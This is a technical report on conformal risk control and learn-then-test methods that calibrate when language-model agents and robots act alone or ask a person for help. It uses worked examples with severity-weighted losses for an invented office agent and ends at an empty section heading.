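# Harm-weighted losses in conformal risk control for agents that act or ask for help

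## Planners that ask for help, and the mistakes they count as equal

An AI agent is a program, usually a language model connected to software tools or a robot, that takes actions to carry out tasks. Before each action it can go ahead alone or hand the decision to a person, and whoever deploys it needs a rule for choosing between the two. The agent should ask often enough for a person to catch its mistakes, but not so often that it saves no work. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can set such a rule from past cases, with a guarantee on how often the agent will be wrong. The usual guarantee counts every error equally. Conformal risk control, a more general method, limits the average of a number that the designer assigns to each error, so a serious error can count for more than a slight one.

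KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know", brought conformal prediction to robots that plan with language models. Its paper, *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), opens with a kitchen robot told to place the bowl in the microwave. There are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and the instruction doesn't specify which. The metal one could damage the microwave or cause a fire, so the robot should ask. Some earlier planners never asked for help. Others asked only when carefully prompted, and did not tie their requests to a success rate the user could choose. *AmbiK* (2025), a paper on ambiguous kitchen instructions, credits KnowNo as the first popular method to combine conformal prediction with a language model in a robot or other embodied agent.

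### From candidate actions to a decision

KnowNo first has the language model write four possible next steps that differ in meaning, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "put the metal bowl in the microwave". The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and labels the five A to E. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which letter is right, and the probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. KnowNo uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which makes raw probabilities a poor basis for comparing differently worded plans.

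These confidences can be badly off, since language models often assign high confidence to false statements. KnowNo therefore uses past cases with known answers to set a cut-off, and keeps the set of options with confidence at or above it. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it makes a help request, showing a person the remaining options and asking for a choice. The person picks the right option if it is listed and halts the robot if it is not. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies this use of set size to decide when to ask for help as the feature that separates KnowNo from an uncalibrated confidence threshold.

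With the two bowls, the robot asks for help if both options clear the cut-off. If only the metal bowl does, the robot puts it in the microwave.

### Computing the cut-off

An imaginary office agent drafts text, sends email and makes payments. Its owner first collects a calibration set of past requests for which the right action is known and which were not used to train the model. The owner also fixes a risk budget, written α. Here α is 0.1, which means that the set of actions the agent keeps may omit the right one for at most 10% of new requests. Statisticians call such an omission miscoverage.

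Each calibration case gets a score, equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the action that turned out to be right. A high score marks a case in which the model gave the right action little credit. Suppose that there are 19 cases, with these scores in rising order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.88

With n calibration cases, the rule takes the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score is 0.70. The agent keeps every action whose score is 0.70 or less, meaning the model's confidence in it is at least 0.30.

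The agent is asked to send Dana the March figures, but the firm employs two people named Dana. The model assigns a probability of 0.55 to one Dana and 0.33 to the other. Both options clear the 0.30 threshold, so the agent asks for help. The next request is to pay an invoice. The model assigns 0.81 to one supplier's account and at most 0.11 to any other option. Only one option clears the threshold, so the agent pays without asking.

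This version of the method, which uses one batch of data to train the model and a separate batch to set the cut-off, is called split conformal prediction. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) derive its guarantee by assuming only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption, as do draws without replacement from a fixed set.

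That assumption explains why the planner uses the 18th score. A new score can fall below the lowest of the 19 calibration scores, between two neighbours, or above the highest, which makes 20 possible positions. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, each position is equally likely. The set leaves out the right action only when that action's score is above the 18th, either between the 18th and 19th or above the 19th. The chance of this is two in 20, or the 10% that the owner allowed.

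The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model's confidences, but a poor model produces larger sets and more help requests. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their main model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which had a marked bias towards the letters D and E. The planner still met its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a paper on steering robot policies, also reports that poorly calibrated confidences lead to overly large sets and make the robot ask for help too often.

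A tighter budget also requires more calibration data. With a budget of 10% and fewer than nine calibration cases, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so no cut-off exists and the agent has to keep every option. A budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases.

The 10% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new requests, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a cut-off that misses more often. KnowNo guards against this by calibrating to a stricter level than the user asked for. With 400 cases and an allowed miss rate of 15%, the formula that Ren and colleagues use puts the stricter level at about 11%, which keeps the miss rate within 15% for 99 of every 100 possible calibration sets. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

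In longer tasks, what a robot sees at each step depends on its previous action, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the complete run, or episode, as a single case and score it by the lowest confidence that the model had in the right action at any step. The resulting cut-off applies at every step, and the budget limits the share of episodes in which the right action is missing from the prediction set at least once. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a method for fine-tuning planners so that they ask for help less, builds its sets in the same way.

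### What the guarantee covers

The mathematics limits how often the right action is missing from the set. To turn this into a guarantee about finished tasks, Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes the relevant objects correctly, that the robot can physically carry out the chosen step, and that the person who gets a help request answers it correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticizes the last assumption, arguing that KnowNo takes correct answers for granted and so doesn't address how to ask questions that people find easy to answer.

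Even where all the assumptions hold, the guarantee does not account for the consequences of a wrong action. A loss is a number, here between 0 and 1, for how badly one decision turned out, and risk is the expected loss over future cases. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, miscoverage is itself a loss, equal to 1 when the right action is missing from the set and 0 when it is present. The miscoverage rate is the corresponding risk. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave scores 1, and so does choosing the wrong soda. If the set holds two wrong options and the person stops the robot, the case also scores 1 and counts against the budget as much as a fire would, even though no harm was done.

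KnowNo's kitchen trials mix errors of this sort. The tasks include putting objects in a drawer, throwing things into the right bin and heating a bowl in a microwave, all under one error level of 15%. The calibration would not show which of these tasks the failures occurred in.

### Two planners with the same miscoverage

The severity weight c expresses how bad an action is if it is wrong, with 1 for the worst harm considered. For the office agent, suppose c is 0.01 for a wrong draft, 0.1 for a wrong email and 1 for an irreversible payment to the wrong account. Suppose also that 1,000 requests arrive, 700 for drafts, 200 for emails and 100 for payments, and that two planners each miss the right action in 100 of these requests. For simplicity, assume that every miss leads the agent to carry out one wrong action of the kind requested.

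| | Severity weight | Planner A: errors | Planner A: weighted loss | Planner B: errors | Planner B: weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft | 0.01 | 90 | 0.9 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Wrong email sent | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Irreversible payment | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Total | | 100 | 2.8 | 100 | 24.4 |

Both planners have a miscoverage of 10% and meet the same guarantee, but the average weighted loss per request is 0.0028 for planner A and 0.0244 for planner B, nearly nine times as much. Planner B sends one payment in five to the wrong place. With 100 errors, the average could range from 0.001 if all were drafts to 0.1 if all were payments. Because no severity exceeds 1, a limit on miscoverage also limits the harm, but only to the level reached when every error is a payment.

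There is some reason to expect the errors to fall unevenly. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that conformal prediction with the score used here, 1 minus the confidence in the right answer, tends to miss too often on hard groups of cases and too rarely on easy ones. If payments are harder for the model than drafts, they will account for more than their share of the misses while the overall rate stays at 10%. The overall rate is also usually not far below the budget. Without ties, plain split conformal prediction with 400 calibration cases and a budget of 10% has an average miscoverage between about 9.75% and 10%.

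Measurements on a robot benchmark support the same conclusion. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) argued that success and help rates do not capture safety, and added an unsafe rate, the share of tasks in which a planner is certain of an unsafe action. Two of the planners they tested with GPT-4 Turbo had similar success and help rates. One retrieves worked examples of reasoning and has no conformal cut-off, and the other is the paper's own method with such a cut-off. The first missed the right action in 12.0% of tasks and asked for help in 65%, while the second missed it in 12.5% and asked for help in 63%. Their unsafe rates were 4.0% and 1.5%, a difference that success and help rates alone would not have shown. On 200 test tasks, that is eight unsafe cases against three, too few to measure the gap precisely, and the model is old.

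KnowNo does let the user account for the stakes by setting the error tolerance. In an example from Princeton Engineering, a surgical robot would have a much lower tolerance than a robot that tidies a living room. That works when all of a robot's errors are about equally grave. The office agent can make both trivial and grave errors, and a single tolerance has to cover both. If its owner wants an average weighted loss of at most 0.001 and can only limit miscoverage, the safe choice is a limit of 0.1%. The owner then needs at least 999 calibration cases. The lower cut-off also applies to drafts as well as payments, so the agent interrupts people more often over drafts, where a mistake has a loss of 0.01.

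Judging each action by its chance of error alone has the same defect. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a read-only search and an irreversible transfer that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The office agent's owner needs a calibration rule in which a missed draft adds 0.01 to the count and a missed payment adds 1. For problems in which some mistakes do more harm than others, Angelopoulos and Bates refer readers to risk-control methods, including conformal risk control and learn-then-test, which accept losses other than the 0 or 1 of miscoverage.

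## Two ways to calibrate against a weighted loss

To make a wrong payment count for more than a wrong draft, the office agent's owner first has to define the loss. Suppose that every action the agent proposes has a risk score s, for example 1 minus the model's confidence in it. The agent acts alone when s is at or below a threshold τ, and otherwise asks for help. For one request, the harm-weighted loss is

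L(τ) = c × 1{wrong} × 1{s ≤ τ}

Here c is the action's severity weight. The factor 1{wrong} is 1 if the action is wrong and 0 otherwise, and 1{s ≤ τ} is 1 if the agent acts alone and 0 if it asks for help. If the agent acts alone, a wrong payment has a loss of 1 and a wrong draft has a loss of 0.01. If the agent asks, the loss is 0, which assumes, as KnowNo does, that the person gives the right answer.

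Several recent systems use a loss of this form. In CASEL, Zhang and colleagues multiply the consequence of an action by whether it failed. In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) multiply a gate, which decides whether to release a language model's answer, by a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the answer is. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phones, uses the same product but sets every harm to 0 or 1. All three need harm labels only for the calibration data, because the running agent uses only the score. However, the owner needs a label for every calibration case, including those in which a cautious agent would have asked, to calculate the loss at each possible threshold.

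As τ rises from 0, the loss on a given request stays at 0 until τ reaches s. If the action is wrong, the loss then jumps to c and stays there. So neither the loss on one request nor the total over many requests ever falls as τ rises. Conformal risk control depends on this property, called monotonicity.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from miscoverage to any monotone loss with an upper limit. Let B be the largest loss that a single case can have, and let L₁ to Lₙ be the losses of the n calibration cases. The owner picks the largest τ for which

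(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the calibration cases and the new request are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new request is at most α. If no threshold satisfies the inequality, the agent asks for help with everything and its loss is 0. In the original paper, the rule uses a parameter that makes the system more cautious as it increases. *CORA* uses the same direction as this report, where a higher threshold gives the agent more freedom to act.

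The proof compares the owner's threshold with a threshold τ* that the owner could compute only by also knowing the new request's loss at every threshold. We define τ* as the largest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. It depends on which n + 1 cases there are, but not on which of them arrived last. Under exchangeability, the new request is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at τ* equals the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α.

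The owner doesn't know the new loss, so they use B instead. The true loss cannot exceed B, so any threshold that satisfies the rule also satisfies the hindsight condition, and the owner's threshold is at most τ*. Because the loss never falls as the threshold rises, the expected loss at the owner's threshold is no higher than at τ*, and therefore at most α.

When the loss is miscoverage, the rule reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction and gives the same cut-off as before, the 18th of the 19 scores.

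A case's loss jumps when τ reaches its score s, so if τ can take any value, the acceptable thresholds are those strictly below some calibration case's score. An owner who rounds τ up to that score also lets through every action tied with it. Choosing τ from a short list fixed in advance avoids this problem.

### The office agent with a budget of 0.01

Suppose the owner sets α at 0.01. Actions within one run of an agent depend on each other, so the owner follows Zhang and colleagues and takes one past request from each of 999 runs. The worst possible action, a wrong irreversible payment, has a severity of 1, so B is 1. The rule becomes (total loss + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.01, so the calibration losses may total at most 9. That allows 9 wrong payments, 90 wrong emails, 900 wrong drafts, or any mixture with a total loss of 9.

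The owner tries five thresholds, with the invented results below. The errors are those that the agent would have carried out alone.

| Threshold τ | Help requests | Wrong drafts | Wrong emails | Wrong payments | Total weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 599 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 439 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 1.85 |
| 0.3 | 299 | 50 | 12 | 3 | 4.70 |
| 0.4 | 199 | 80 | 20 | 6 | 8.80 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 110 | 30 | 9 | 13.10 |

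The highest threshold with a total of 9 or less is 0.4. If the owner had counted every error as 1, the same limit would have allowed nine errors of any kind. The agent makes 12 errors even at 0.1, so none of the five thresholds would pass and it would have to ask about all 999 requests. With the weights, the agent asks for help 800 fewer times but makes six wrong payments instead of none.

Whatever the data, the weighted rule never picks a lower threshold than the unweighted rule, because no severity exceeds 1 and so a case's weighted loss is never larger than its unweighted loss. At a higher threshold, the agent takes all the actions it took before and may take more, including payments. With the same α and risk scores, weighting therefore loosens control of minor errors without tightening control of the worst ones. The calibration data may contain at most 9 wrong payments, with or without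 the weights.

Only a smaller α reduces the number of wrong payments. At α = 0.005, the losses may total at most 4, which lowers the threshold to 0.2 and leaves one wrong payment. At α = 0.002, they may total at most 1, which lowers the threshold to 0.1. The agent then makes no wrong payments but asks for help with 599 requests.

An owner who moves from counting errors to weighting them should therefore choose a new α. An α of 0.01 means one mistake per 100 requests when errors are unweighted, but when they are weighted it means harm equal to one irreversible wrong payment per 100 requests, which may be far more than the owner would accept. With weighted errors, an α of 0.01 would at least allow planner A from the earlier comparison and rule out planner B. But the average loss is still the same for 900 wrong drafts as for 9 wrong payments, whereas measures of the tail of the losses distinguish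 between them.

As with miscoverage, the agent tends to use most of its budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases and losses without shared jumps, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). For the office agent, this lower bound is 0.008, assuming the threshold can take any value and an agent that never asked would exceed the budget. In a test on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of the polyp the system missed, they set α at 0.1 and measured an average loss of 0.0987. Owners should therefore choose a budget they would accept as the actual average loss.

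### The smallest budget that the data can support

Even when the calibration losses are all zero, the left side of the rule equals B/(n + 1), so the owner cannot use a budget below that value. With B = 1, the owner needs at least 999 calibration cases for a budget of 0.001 and 9,999 for 0.0001, the same minimums as for miscoverage.

At exactly these sizes, the calibration losses must total zero, so a single wrong draft rules out a threshold. With 999 cases and a budget of 0.001, the owner therefore gains nothing from the weights. With 1,999 cases, the losses may total 1, which allows 100 wrong drafts under the weighted rule but only one if all errors count alike.

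B has to be the largest loss that could occur, even if it is larger than any in the calibration set. If the agent can make payments, its owner must set B at 1 even when none of the 999 calibration cases includes a wrong payment. Removing the agent's access to the payment system lowers B to 0.1, because a wrong email is then the worst it can do. A budget of 0.001 would then need only 99 cases.

Grouping the calibration cases raises the smallest usable budget. Pang and colleagues split the cases into batches and resample or average within each, which makes the threshold steadier and reduces the number of calls to the model. Their rule adds 1/(G + 1) for G batches instead of 1/(n + 1) for n cases. With 1,000 cases in 100 batches, the smallest usable budget is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is about ten times the minimum without batching.

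### Learn-then-test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. Besides α, the owner chooses δ, the acceptable probability of certifying a threshold that breaks the budget. The steps for the office agent are as follows.

1. Before looking at the calibration data, the owner lists the candidate thresholds and puts them in order, usually with the most cautious first. Each has a null hypothesis, which is that its true risk is greater than α.
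2. For each threshold, the owner computes a p-value from the calibration losses. A small p-value means that losses this low would be unlikely if the true risk were above α.
3. The owner goes through the list in order. A threshold with a p-value of δ or less receives a certificate. At the first larger p-value, the owner stops.
4. The owner may use any certified threshold, and can look at the data to decide which. The natural choice is the one with the fewest help requests.

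For losses between 0 and 1, the paper recommends the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, which combines inequalities by two mathematicians of those names. Let R be the average calibration loss, or α if the average is larger. The p-value is the smaller of

exp(−n × h(R, α)) and e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR⌉)

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), e is about 2.718, and ⌈nR⌉ is the total loss rounded up to a whole number. Bin(n, α) stands for the number of errors in n independent cases that each have probability α of an error. Both expressions are upper limits on the same probability, which is why the owner may take the smaller.

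With n = 999, α = 0.01 and a total loss of 3, the first expression is 0.033 and the second is 0.028, so the p-value is 0.028. With a total loss of 4, they are 0.096 and 0.078, so the p-value is 0.078. At δ = 0.05, the owner can therefore accept a total of 3 but not 4, and the exact limit for a single threshold is about 3.35. This limit allows 3 wrong payments, 33 wrong emails or 335 wrong drafts, compared with 9, 90 or 900 under conformal risk control.

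The p-values for the first three of the five thresholds in the table are about 0.0002, 0.006 and 0.17. The owner certifies thresholds 0.1 and 0.2 and stops at 0.3. With τ = 0.2 the agent asks for help 439 times instead of 199, and makes one wrong payment in the calibration data instead of six.

This procedure, called fixed-sequence testing, needs no correction for trying several thresholds. The owner can certify thresholds that break the budget only if the first of them on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The better-known Bonferroni correction instead divides δ by the number of candidates. For a list of 100 thresholds, it would require a p-value of at most 0.0005, and the owner could no longer certify the threshold of 0.2. However, fixed-sequence testing can stop too early if the list begins with thresholds that perform badly.

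If the calibration cases are drawn independently from the same source as future requests, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold has a true risk of at most α. Independence is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. The method also needs about three times as much data at the smallest budgets. When no calibration case incurs a loss, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, so at δ = 0.05 a budget of 0.01 requires 299 cases and a budget of 0.0001 requires 29,956.

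The choice of p-value matters a lot when the budget is small. Zhang and colleagues use the simplest form of Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average calibration loss. For 999 cases that margin is 0.039, so even 999 cases without a loss would not certify a budget of 0.01. That would take 14,979 cases without a loss. If every loss is 0 or 1, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues can use the binomial probability without the factor e. An owner who counts only wrong payments could then accept 4 of them in the 999 cases, with a p-value of 0.029.

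### Average performance and a single calibration set

Conformal risk control accepts a total of 9 where learn-then-test accepts about 3, because their guarantees differ. In the conference version of *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024) contrast a guarantee in expectation with one in probability. Suppose many firms use the same agent, and each draws its own 999 cases from the same source. Conformal risk control limits the average risk across these firms, so some can be over budget as long as others are far enough below it. Learn-then-test limits the share of firms whose risk is over budget.

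The difference is large enough to matter for the office agent. Suppose that only payments can go wrong, that no scores tie, and that the agent would exceed the budget if it never asked. With a budget of 0.01, conformal risk control sets the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score among the wrong payments. The true risk then exceeds 0.01 if a threshold with a true risk of exactly 0.01 would let through fewer than ten errors in the 999 calibration cases, which has a binomial probability of 46%. For about one calibration set in 20, the true risk is above roughly 0.016. Learn-then-test with δ = 0.05 keeps the risk at or below 0.01 for at least 95% of calibration sets.

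The polyp experiment had a similar spread. Over 1,000 random splits into 1,000 calibration and 781 test images, the average test loss had a mean of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114, with a budget of 0.1. Part of that spread is noise from the limited number of test images, but many individual calibrations clearly ended above the budget.

A vendor that calibrates an agent separately for hundreds of customers has some reason to care about the average across them. The owner of one office agent has a single calibration set and will use the resulting threshold for as long as the agent runs, so for wrong payments the stricter guarantee justifies the extra help requests. KnowNo's stricter calibration level serves the same purpose.

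### When help requests have a cost of their own

The harm-weighted loss is 0 whenever the agent asks, so an agent that asks about everything is perfect by this measure. An owner might want to charge for interruptions as well. Suppose that each help request adds 0.005, half the severity of a wrong draft:

L(τ) = c × 1{wrong} × 1{s ≤ τ} + 0.005 × 1{s > τ}

This loss is no longer monotone. If the agent would pay an invoice correctly, raising τ past that action's score lowers the loss from 0.005 to 0. If the payment would be wrong, the same change raises the loss from 0.005 to 1. The total loss falls at first, as the agent stops asking about easy requests, and rises later, as it starts to make mistakes. The table shows the loss with this charge for the office agent's 999 cases, with a repaired version in the last column.

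| Threshold τ | Total loss with help charge | Total after taking each case's running maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 5.24 |
| 0.2 | 4.05 | 6.69 |
| 0.3 | 6.20 | 9.37 |
| 0.4 | 9.80 | 13.27 |

The last step of the conformal risk control proof fails for such a loss. The owner's threshold is still no higher than the hindsight threshold τ*, but a lower threshold may now have a higher loss.

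Angelopoulos and colleagues give an extreme example of the failure. A system has one safe setting, where the loss is always 0, and many other settings, where the loss on each case is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of all other cases and settings. Each of these other settings has a true risk of p, but if there are enough of them, one will have a low average loss on the calibration data by luck. The rule selects that setting, and its loss on the new case is again 1 with probability p. Since p can be close to 1, the expected loss can be close to the maximum, whatever α the owner chose.

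The expected loss depends on the number of settings and the number of calibration cases. With p = 0.5, α = 0.2 and 20 calibration cases, a given bad setting passes the rule with a probability of about 0.0013. If there are 100 bad settings, the expected loss is 0.06, well within the budget. With 1,000 it is 0.36, and with 10,000 it is almost 0.5. With 100 calibration cases, the probability that a given bad setting passes is below one in a billion, and even 10,000 bad settings add almost nothing to the expected loss. The example is artificial, since a real agent makes the same decision on most requests at neighbouring thresholds, and the losses at those thresholds rise and fall together.

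The same paper offers a repair in which the owner replaces each case's loss at τ with the highest loss at τ or any more cautious threshold. This running maximum never falls as τ rises, so the original theorem applies. It is also never lower than the real loss, so the limit holds for the real loss too.

The repair makes the rule much more conservative for the office agent. Every request starts with a loss of 0.005, when the agent always asks, and after the repair it keeps at least that much at every threshold. Handling a request correctly without help therefore no longer lowers the loss. The losses may total 9 points, and the help charge uses up 5 of them at every threshold. The repaired rule chooses 0.2, with 439 help requests, although the actual total at 0.3 is only 6.20. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for losses that are already close to monotone. Taking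 the running maximum of the average loss, instead of each case's loss, would allow 0.3, but their proof for this variant holds only in the limit of unlimited calibration data.

Learn-then-test does not need monotone losses, because it tests each threshold separately. It can also certify several risks together, such as a limit on harm and another on help requests, so the owner does not have to assign a loss to interruptions. With the single combined loss and the list from 0.1 to 0.5, the p-value at 0.1 is 0.047 and the owner certifies that threshold. At 0.2 the total of 4.05 is too high and the test stops. If the owner had started the list with "always ask", usually the safe choice, its total of 5.00 would have failed and the test would have stopped without certifying anything. The owner must put thresholds that are likely to pass first, and choose the order without looking at the calibration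 data.

### Two results from 2026 on non-monotone losses

Two papers from 2026 examine how much of the averaged guarantee holds without monotonicity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives the guarantee from stability, meaning that adding or removing one calibration case hardly changes the loss at the chosen threshold. Instability is measured by β, an upper bound on how much higher the average loss is when each case's threshold is calibrated without that case than when all cases are included. If the expected loss on a new case would be at most α − β with that case included in calibration, it is at most α without it. The theorem assumes that the cases are exchangeable and that the procedure ignores their order. For monotone losses, β is 0, which recovers the original result.

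For other losses, someone has to find β, and Angelopoulos derives limits on it under several sets of conditions. For smooth losses, the excess over the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the average loss crosses α at a clear slope and does not come close to α at other, distant thresholds. For arbitrary losses on a grid of thresholds, the excess shrinks roughly as 1/√n if the cases are independent and one setting is perfectly safe. He also treats classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low, where the aim is to limit the error rate among the answers they give. That rate is not monotone, since a looser threshold adds both right and wrong answers. The limit on β depends on how many places the threshold moves in the ranking of cases when one case is removed. This number tends to be small if the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones well.

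He estimates β by the bootstrap, drawing many artificial calibration sets from the real one and averaging the result. For an image classifier with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimate was 0.006, and without any correction the accuracy ended just below the target. For false positives in polyp images, the estimate was about 0.00007. A correction of 0.006 is minor when the budget is 0.1, but it would take more than half of the office agent's 0.01. He acknowledges that there is no proof yet that the bootstrap estimate is large enough, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't fully apply to the procedure he tested.

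Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, avoid the need to estimate stability. They assume independent cases, losses between 0 and B, a finite list of m thresholds, and a safest threshold whose average loss is within the budget. Under these conditions, the ordinary rule has an expected loss of at most α + D, where

D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m)))

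The owner can restore the original limit by running the rule with α − D in place of α, provided that the safest threshold also meets this lower level. D grows slowly with the number of thresholds. With 10,000 cases and B = 1, it is 0.0178 for 100 thresholds and 0.0192 for 200. There are cases in which the excess is of order √(ln(m)/n), so a better proof could not remove it for the ordinary rule in general.

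Aldirawi and colleagues tested the correction on an object detector, with a loss that combined missed objects and a penalty for reporting too many. The budget was 0.33, with 2,500 calibration images and 200 thresholds. Over 3,000 random splits, the ordinary rule had an average loss close to the budget and exceeded it in about 48% of splits. Taking the running maximum of each loss cut this to about 2%, but raised the average number of objects reported per image from 5.1 to 12.6. The corrected rule exceeded the budget in about 1% of splits and reported an average of 8.7 objects per image. But the formula sets its stricter level at about 0.29, and the safest threshold had a measured loss of about 0.32, so the experiment appears not to meet the condition for the exact guarantee, which they say they did not establish there.

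The correction is too large for an agent with a small harm budget. With 999 cases and only five thresholds, D is about 0.041, four times the office agent's whole budget of 0.01. The owner would need roughly 17,000 cases before α − D rose above zero. D is this large mostly because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of the losses but not on how rarely they occur, and the paper's appendix develops tighter versions for losses that vary little. The Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value does become sharper as α shrinks, which is why learn-then-test could certify a threshold of 0.1 for the same loss with 999 cases.

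## A robot that limits both wrong actions and help requests

Learn-then-test can certify limits on both mistakes and help requests. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, built a robot planner on this idea, called Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP). The user sets one limit on how often the right action is missing from the robot's options and another on how often the robot asks for help.

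### From intents to actions

RCIP starts from what the person might want, called intents, whereas KnowNo starts from candidate actions. In one RCIP task, a person has begun sorting objects into separate bins for vegetables, toys and orange things, and the robot has to place a carrot. A vision-language model uses an image of the bins to assign a confidence to each possible intent.

The program keeps every intent with a confidence at or above a cut-off, and a separate planner finds the best action for each. Intents that lead to the same action count as one option, with their confidences added. As in KnowNo, the robot acts alone if one action remains, and asks the person what they want if several do. If none remains, it stops and the task counts as a failure. Merging intents avoids unnecessary questions. For example, a robot that can't tell whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce" doesn't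 need to ask, because a carrot goes into the same bin either way.

RCIP also tunes the model's temperature, a number that controls how sharply the confidences differ. Halving the temperature squares every confidence and rescales the results to add up to 1. This preserves the ranking of options within one request, but it can change how options from different requests rank against each other.

Suppose the office agent has an email to send and an invoice to pay. It assigns confidences of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 to three possible recipients, and the second is right. It assigns 0.70 and 0.30 to two supplier accounts, and the first is right. The cut-off can be no higher than 0.28 if it is to keep the right recipient. Both supplier accounts are above that cut-off, so the agent asks about the payment as well as the email. Halving the temperature changes the confidences to 0.57, 0.22 and 0.21 for the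 recipients and 0.84 and 0.16 for the accounts. A cut-off of 0.22 then keeps the right recipient but removes the wrong account, so the agent asks only about the email.

### Certifying two budgets together

Lidard and colleagues tried 2,000 cut-offs at each of five temperatures. For each setting, RCIP computes one p-value for missed actions and another for help requests, and it certifies the setting only if the larger p-value is small enough. The most cautious settings tend to fail the test for help requests, so RCIP starts the test sequence at several points across the grid and divides δ among them.

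Suppose the office agent's owner wants an average harm of at most 0.01 and wants the agent to ask for help on at most 50% of requests, with δ = 0.05. Dividing δ among the five thresholds means that each p-value must be at most 0.01. A threshold of 0.1 fails because the agent asks for help on about 60% of requests. A threshold of 0.3 fails on harm, with a p-value of 0.17. Only 0.2 passes both tests, with a p-value of 0.006 for harm and a much smaller one for help. If the owner lowers the help budget to 40%, no threshold passes both tests, because at 0.2 the agent asks for help on about 44% of requests.

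Lidard and colleagues found the same thing in a simulated driving task. As they tightened the budget for missed actions, fewer settings also met the help budget, until none did. The user then has to relax a budget or find a better model. More calibration data help only if some setting actually meets both budgets.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, include this outcome in the output of a system that recommends actions from medical images. They test how often the set contains the right diagnosis and, separately, how often a severe case receives a harmful action. At a 5% limit on such actions, policies for chest X-rays and skin images passed both tests. At 1%, none of their three applications did, and the system returned a policy labeled as uncertified.

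Another option is to limit one risk and make the other as small as the data allow. *Conformal Non-Coverage Risk Control (CNCRC)*, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, limits the risk from catastrophic omissions and tries to keep its prediction sets usable by reducing their ambiguity. It gives harmful omissions more weight in the scores it uses to build the sets, and users can choose between maximum robustness and maximum efficiency. In experiments, it met strict risk limits in adversarial settings and outperformed the comparison methods on a large clinical benchmark. For an agent that asks for help whenever its set holds more than one action, a smaller set avoids a request only if it contains a single action.

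### Budgets over several steps

For tasks with several steps, RCIP calibrates on whole episodes, as KnowNo does. The limit on help requests adds a complication, because in the calibration episodes the robot has taken the right action at every earlier step. After a wrong action, a deployed robot may face situations unlike any in the calibration data and ask for help far more often.

Lidard and colleagues handle this by assuming the worst case. Let α₁ be the budget for episodes in which the right action is missing, and αₖ the budget for some other event, such as a help request. Even if the other event happens in every episode where the right action is missing, its overall rate is at most α₁ + αₖ. A user who will accept help requests in 40% of episodes, with α₁ at 15%, therefore has to calibrate the help rate to 25%. If the user will accept help requests in at most 15% of episodes, the help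 budget is zero and the method can't certify any setting.

Both losses that Lidard and colleagues tested are yes-or-no events, so a carrot in the wrong bin and a collision count the same. The single-step method would work with a severity-weighted loss without change. The argument for several steps also extends to any loss between 0 and 1, because an episode that goes off course can add at most 1 to the loss. But a harm budget of 0.01 combined with an α₁ of 0.15 would guarantee only that average harm is at most 0.16.

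### Fewer questions at the same success rate

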